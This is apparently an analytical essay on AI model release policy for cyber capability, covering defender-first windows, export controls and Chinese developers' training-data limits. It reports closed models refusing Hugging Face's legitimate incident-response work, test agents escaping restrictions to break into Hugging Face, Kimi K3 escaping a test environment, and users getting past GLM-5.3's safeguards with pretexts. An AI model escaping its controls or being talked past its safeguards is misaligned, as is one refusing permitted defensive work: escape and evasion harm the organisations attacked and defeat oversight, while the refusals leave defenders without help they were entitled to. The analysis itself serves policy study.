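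The company may still be right to withhold the model. Releasing it would give defenders access 17 months sooner, but it would also give adversaries access a year sooner, and they might do more damage in that year than the defenders could prevent.

### Who gains most from release

Suppose a capability is worth q to a group that has it. On a date t years from now, the expected gain from having released it at once is:

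q × e^(−λt)

The second part is the chance that the group would still have no substitute on that date. With the baseline rates and equal usefulness, release gives defenders 50% of the capability's value after one year and sophisticated adversaries 39%, because the adversaries are more likely to have found a substitute anyway. This order can reverse if the capability is more useful to adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds slightly more to the adversaries because the capability is five times as useful to them.

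Opportunistic adversaries have hardly any other source for the capability. If their rate λ is close to zero, e^(−λt) is close to one, so release gives them nearly the full capability.

The claim that "they will get it anyway" is therefore most plausible for a hostile state and least plausible for a small group with little skill. Withholding may delay such a group most, even if the group ignores every threat and treaty.

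But a large gain in capability need not mean a large gain in harm. Some weak groups would do little with a powerful hacking tool, and Commey's comparison multiplies each group's gain by the harm that group can do with the tool. Weak groups may also far outnumber hostile intelligence services. Withholding a tool takes nothing from a hostile state that already has a substitute, and it can deprive defenders of something useful, so the policy has to be justified by the misuse or lasting damage it prevents elsewhere.

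### The chance of a head start

A company can also give its AI model to chosen defenders first and to the public later, an arrangement that Commey calls a defender-first window. The defenders get a real head start only if they put protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. The chance that they manage it is:

μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

- μ is the yearly rate at which the chosen defenders finish deploying protection.
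- λ is the yearly rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute.
- τ is the length of the window in years.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The first part is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

With μ = 2.5 (Commey's baseline), λ = 2 and a window of half a year, for example, the defenders need about five months on average and the adversaries six. The first part is 2.5/4.5, or 0.556, and the second is 1 − e^(−2.25), or 0.895, so the defenders have a head start about 50% of the time. The adversaries finish first about 40% of the time, and in the remaining 10% or so the public release comes before either has finished.

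Doubling the window to a year raises the defenders' chance to only 55%, but doubling their speed raises it to 69%. On these numbers, a company would do better to pay for faster patching than to withhold its model for longer.

The odds are much worse in Commey's own example. With μ = 0.5, λ = 4 and a window of one year, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. The chance of a head start is then about 11.0%, and an endless window would raise it only to 11.1%. He recommends tying the window to milestones such as tested patches, since a long embargo can pass without protecting anyone.

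The formula treats protection as a single event, but the members of Project Glasswing had thousands of flaws to fix. If defenders fix each flaw at the same average speed, a 50% chance means they can expect to fix about half of them in time, and an attacker may need only one of the others. Commey also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, although at least one group gained access to Mythos through a supplier.

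### Comparing four policies

Commey compares the defender-first window with three other policies: keeping the AI model closed, publishing its parameters at once with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. For each policy he adds up the benefits of access, the harm from both kinds of adversary, the protection that defenders produce, and a one-time penalty for losses that cannot be undone, since nobody can recall a published model.

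He ran the comparison with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread across ranges he chose, and repeated it with narrower and wider ranges. Each policy came out best for at least one combination.

| Policy | Best in main ranges | Best in wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Closed | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

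These percentages are shares of the settings tested, not probabilities. Keeping the model closed was best in only 7.7% of settings with the narrowest ranges, and that share quadrupled with the widest. Commey also assumed that more open policies always bring more benefits, and varied only the size of those benefits. The 43.6% therefore mostly reflects his choice of inputs and is weak support for open release.

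The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Closed access was best in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes had a smaller effect, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. In these settings, the case for withholding depends more on how much harm opportunistic attackers would do than on how fast sophisticated ones are. In a simpler version of the model, severe opportunistic misuse can make release worse than control however fast sophisticated adversaries are.

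The baseline assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, which probably makes open release look too good for hacking. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts with simple techniques, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes forum users who needed only a basic false pretext to get past GLM-5.2's. If safeguards stop few people, the policy that did best in Commey's comparison becomes more like the one that did worst.

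### When a substitute becomes public

Commey includes foreign releases among the ways to get a substitute, but in his model each group's waiting time is independent of the others'. A criminal gang could therefore get a foreign open-weight AI model in March and a hospital could get the same one in November, when in reality both can download it on the day it comes out. Commey acknowledges that his model rules out events that affect every group at once.

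The model can also include a public release. Suppose his baseline rates cover only private routes such as theft, and opportunistic adversaries have no private route. Suppose also that a comparable open-weight model appears at a rate of 3 a year, which means an average wait of four months. Every group's rate then rises by 3 a year. The table gives the share of the capability that an immediate release would add for each group in this invented case.

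| Group | After 3 months, private routes only | After 3 months, with public substitutes | After 1 year, private routes only | After 1 year, with public substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 79% | 37% | 39% | 2% |
| Defenders | 84% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| Opportunistic adversaries | 100% | 47% | 100% | 5% |

The weakest attackers still gain the most from release, but after a year the gain is small for everyone. Withholding a model delays attackers only until another developer publishes a comparable one. A model comparable at building exploits was published about four months after Mythos Preview. If every developer able to build such a model withheld it, the delay could be much longer.

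A group that can download a model may still be unable to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which few small groups own. But a group may not need its own chips, because other companies rent out access to open-weight models. AISI estimated the cost of a long simulated attack at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Renting does give the company hosting the model a chance to notice what the group is doing.

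It is also unrealistic to assume a constant monthly chance of finding a substitute, because a rival that starts work after an announcement is unlikely to finish the next day. With μ = 2.5 and a half-year window, defenders have a 43% chance if the adversaries' wait is random and averages four months, but a 57% chance if the substitute always arrives after exactly four months. Commey's formula may therefore be a little too pessimistic about defenders when rivals need a fairly predictable time to catch up.

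### Release dates and waiting times

AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. That is the gap between the models' release dates, and an actor's wait can be shorter or longer. A spy who steals a closed model doesn't wait for an open one, and a hospital may need months after a model comes out to get approval, hardware and trained staff. λ would be between 1.7 and 3 a year only if the average wait were the same as the gap.

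The lag is still a rough upper limit on the wait for someone who can use an open-weight model as soon as it appears. By that standard, Commey's waits look long for hacking in 2026. Even in his widest ranges, defenders wait at least eight months on average, which may be realistic for a hospital but is too long for a security company.

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders wait and how many attackers could act only if there were an easy public release. Another is how often the safeguards on closed models block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get an exception. One incident gives some evidence on that.

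### The response at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, identify the passwords and keys they had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

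Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's staff first sent this material to closed models. Because it was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, the safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the records from leaving the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open-source models before the two companies' teams made contact.

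This shows that a defender can be unable to use a capability it has already paid for. Fable was on general sale at the time, but Hugging Face did not have permission to use it for this job. The attacking agents did not face this obstacle because OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards.

The incident is weaker evidence that withholding generally delays defenders more than adversaries. The attacker was an escaped test, so the incident doesn't show how long a hostile group would need to find a substitute. Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals. Its staff also work with open-weight models every day and had the hardware to run one, unlike most victims of an attack. No one gave the same records to a closed model without safeguards, which might have worked faster.

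GLM-5.2 had been public for less than four weeks when the attack began. Its release gave both attackers and this defender a new tool, as one would expect when a substitute becomes available to everyone at once.

Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Providers can also approve defenders in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders after the breach, according to TechRadar. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some safeguards for approved users. Anthropic aims to decide within two days on applications that cover incident response, and within two weeks on those from people who test defences by attacking them. It says the second group currently takes longer because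 of high demand.

These are targets, not measured waits, but they are far shorter than the 17 months in Commey's baseline. If Anthropic meets them, much of the delay to defenders comes from the provider's paperwork, which it can shorten without giving attackers the same access. Two days is still long in an attack that lasts five, so the arrangement mainly helps organisations that apply before they need access.

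## Chinese AI developers' limits on cyber capability in late 2026

In 2026 Chinese companies published most of the leading open-weight models, so their choices largely determined how long American withholding could delay attackers. That autumn, several of them began to limit what their models could do for hackers. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that the change followed a government proposal to ban exports of such technology. The companies may also have been following an American example. If the limits last, American withholding will delay attackers for longer.

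### What the companies changed

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and published its weights on 4 November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later training exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

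Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program's source code and a short hint, and must make the program run code chosen by the attacker. With three attempts at each task, a version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The Indian Express notes that nobody has independently verified these results.

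The difference may be due to chance. Moonshot also reported scores on this test for two other Chinese models (see the table below). All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks on which the models solved 19, 17, 18 and 12. If the test had 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer without the data, which could easily be chance. The percentages would also fit a test of 42 tasks, but a difference of four tasks out of 42 is not much more convincing.

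| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given | Not given | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |

These scores come from ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release. Even with the data removed, K3.1 Pro scored higher on all three tests than GLM-5.3, which CAISI had earlier ranked first among open-weight models. If the scores are right, Moonshot gave attackers a better tool than GLM-5.3, but a weaker one than it could have released.

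That is consistent with the company's promise, which was only that its open weights would not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The table cannot be used to check this, because all three American models in it came out in September. AISI had already measured a gap of four to seven months before Moonshot announced any limit, so a three-month lag would not be new.

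Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company kept training material on finding and fixing flaws but filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Hy4 may still be of some use to attackers, who also need to find flaws. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that the model made break-ins easier, and the company planned to publish the weights later with a report on its safety tests.

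Alibaba went further and unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson report no explanation from the company. They also report that Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. The reviews may have delayed the release, but GLM-5.3 still nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

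By the day after K3.1 Pro's release, Agent Arena, a public ranking of general usefulness based on real users' sessions, had placed it first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. No independent test of its hacking ability seems to have appeared by mid-November. Such a test could follow the British and American governments' test of its predecessor, Kimi K3. According to NIST, the American standards agency, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks in that test. But outsiders could not repeat Moonshot's comparison, because only Moonshot has the version that scored 90.5%.

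### The draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. AI accounts for 23 of them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 licence requirements among the 40. As Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, summarises the draft, it would ban exports of:

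- AI with strong hacking ability, judged by how often it succeeds at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments and copying itself
- models trained on "core data", which would seriously threaten political security, the economy or social order if it leaked
- advanced AI agents for critical infrastructure, core government work or the armed forces
- very accurate systems for detecting faked content in data that crosses the border

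Companies would need a licence to export AI that discovers and exploits software flaws, or the core technology of a leading model. A model counts as leading if it has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk reports that four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold by 20 October. None is thought to have passed the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

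The exemptions are wide. Foreign customers could still use a licensed model through an online service, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). World Journal's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* reports that the commerce ministry does not plan to control technology that is already public and expects to clear open-source releases almost as soon as companies report them. The ministry issues no licences for banned items, so it is less clear what would happen to an open-weight model that was good enough at hacking to fall under the ban.

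The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson were still calling the rules a draft that month. But one part took effect at once, and companies must now register any export of the listed technologies in advance. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) cites a state media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax have done so, though the report did not name the models. Registration does not seem to have prevented large releases so far, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 19 days after the draft came out. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final, because the rules will not cover what is already public. So the draft could lead companies to release some of the models it was meant to control earlier than they otherwise would.

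### Why they did it

Chinese companies limited their models after American companies did, but this order does not show that the American limits caused the Chinese ones. At least six explanations are possible, and several could be true together.

The best evidence for an *American example* would be a Chinese developer or official naming American withholding as a reason for China's limits, but nobody seems to have published such a statement. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the opposite. It accused Washington of using export bans to protect its dominance and added that China was "not following this path", but it would be expected to say this whether or not the American example had influenced China. In July Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China "may make the same calculation as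 the US" about dangerous open models, though the two governments could do so independently.

Some details suggest borrowing from the United States. The draft's training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations matches the one in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and the commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice. This suggests that American rules influenced where Beijing set its threshold, though it is little evidence of why Beijing wanted one. Zhipu's warnings before the release of GLM-5.3 resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but security researchers were privately warning software makers about flaws long before Glasswing.

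American decisions might influence Moonshot more directly. The company judges its open-weight models against closed models that are already public. If it treats this as a rule, American companies that wait longer to release a model will also make Moonshot wait, even if no one at Moonshot admires their restraint.

One of Beijing's official reasons for its planned AI export curbs is fear of attack on China itself. A commerce ministry spokesperson cited the risk that "non-state actors or malicious entities" would attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An export ban is weak evidence of this fear, because it would not stop anyone inside China from using the technology. Stricter rules at home would be stronger evidence, so the explanation gets some support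 from the economic planning agency's statement in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

If Beijing mainly wanted to *protect strategic assets*, it would probably also control valuable technology that is of little use to attackers. The 40 items it has proposed to control do include 12 solar technologies and five biomedical ones. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees AI hacking ability itself as a strategic asset. Chinese officials may not separate this motive from safety. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security".

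*Commercial motives* fit Alibaba best. A company that keeps a model's weights can charge everyone who uses it. The draft strengthens this incentive because it would exempt online services, while Alibaba might need licences to export the weights of its planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. Internal documents or a statement from Alibaba could confirm or rule out this motive, but neither has appeared. Moonshot published its weights, so its limits are harder to explain this way, though they might reassure business customers.

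The summer's incidents with AI agents may have influenced the draft's wording. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems, and Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment at AISI, though it did not attack anyone. The draft would ban AI that often escapes from test environments or copies itself, and the ministry said it wanted AI to remain "under human control". In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had also browsed the web in unintended ways (Sunil and Baptista, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*). Hy4 came out the next month, but filtering lessons on exploits out of its training data would do little to prevent that kind of browsing.

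The US-China talks of September led to plans for the two governments to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo* mentions this as background to the draft. A written commitment on hacking ability or open weights would be good evidence that the talks mattered, but neither government has announced one.

Timing rules out some simple versions of these explanations. The account affiliated with the state broadcaster said work on the revision began in the first half of 2026. If so, neither the July incidents nor the September talks started it, although either could have changed its content. The date is uncertain because the account had a reason to make the rules look carefully considered. Zhipu's security reviews also came before the talks.

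Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft. It had to remove the security data before it finished training the model, so it almost certainly made that decision before the draft was public. But the ministries had consulted companies while they wrote the rules, and Moonshot may have known what was coming. Several competitors acted within weeks of each other, and the simplest explanation is probably that they wanted to stay ahead of expected regulation. The ministries' motive for the draft seems to have been more a mixture of asset protection and fear of attack.

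### Making restraint believable

American officials would gain more from these limits if they could trust them, as would Chinese officials from American decisions to withhold models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a more extreme version of the problem, in which the United States might develop AI so powerful that rivals feared for their survival and considered attacking first. Restraint in the paper means a policy of not using such AI to threaten other countries' existence, which is different from withholding a model, but much of the paper's discussion of credible promises applies to both.

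A promise made between equals is weak evidence of what either will do after getting far ahead, and a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial then. Moonshot's promise not to extend the frontier has this weakness, because a company that is behind gives up little by making such a promise.

Intentions also change, either because new people take charge or because the current leaders change their minds. Alibaba built one of the world's most downloaded families of open-weight models, then withheld the weights of its newest flagship. A company that now limits its models could just as easily stop limiting them.

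Patell and Guest suggest that a state could sometimes overcome these problems with a *foreclosure guarantee*, an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the state to do what its rival fears. Such a guarantee is hard to give for hacking ability, because anyone who has a model's file can copy it, and a company can hardly prove that it has deleted a model. To find out what its model lost through the removal, Moonshot trained a version for comparison that was better at hacking, and outsiders cannot tell what has become of that version. Visiting Moonshot's offices would not settle the question, just as touring a converted American laboratory did not settle Soviet doubts about germ weapons in 1972.

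Published weights are easier to check, because anyone with enough computing power can test them. Moonshot has therefore risked some of its reputation, because a test that found much greater hacking ability would embarrass it. A test in which the model hacked poorly would be less conclusive, since the testers might not have tried hard enough or a little extra training might restore the skill. Washington would learn even less from the proposed export ban, because Chinese agencies could keep any hacking AI that the ban stopped companies from selling abroad. Nixon, by contrast, said that the United States would destroy its biological weapons.

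Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure of the danger. A government that doubts whether a decisive lead is possible, or expects any lead to be temporary, can decide against attacking if it is confident enough in its rival's restraint, even without complete proof. They also note that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Officials in either country may therefore read a private company's decision to limit a model as a signal from its government, even if the government had no part in it.

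### What criminals and terrorists can still get

If the strongest new models are released without weights or with less hacking ability, criminals will have fewer good substitutes for the closed models that American companies withhold. This holds even if the criminals don't believe that anyone is exercising restraint.

People got past GLM-5.3's refusals with simple cover stories. Removing training data avoids this weakness, because a cover story can't draw out what a model never learned. But K3.1 Pro evidently learned a lot anyway, since a model that understands programs well can often work out how to break them. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing the data a good balance between cost and effectiveness but not a complete solution.

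A capable group could also restore the missing skills. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence allows users to modify and fine-tune the model, and a ban would be unlikely to stop criminals anyway. Fine-tuning a model of that size would be expensive, however. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, far too much for an ordinary gaming computer. A small terrorist cell would probably have to rent access to the unmodified model, so removing the skills is likely to hinder small cells most.

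These limits don't affect models already downloaded. AISI warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. A copy of GLM-5.3 will become less useful to attackers only gradually, as software makers use better models to check their code.

The effect of the limits also depends on the least restrictive developer, because an attacker can choose any available model. In October CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson do not list DeepSeek among the companies that have reduced their models' hacking ability, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test.
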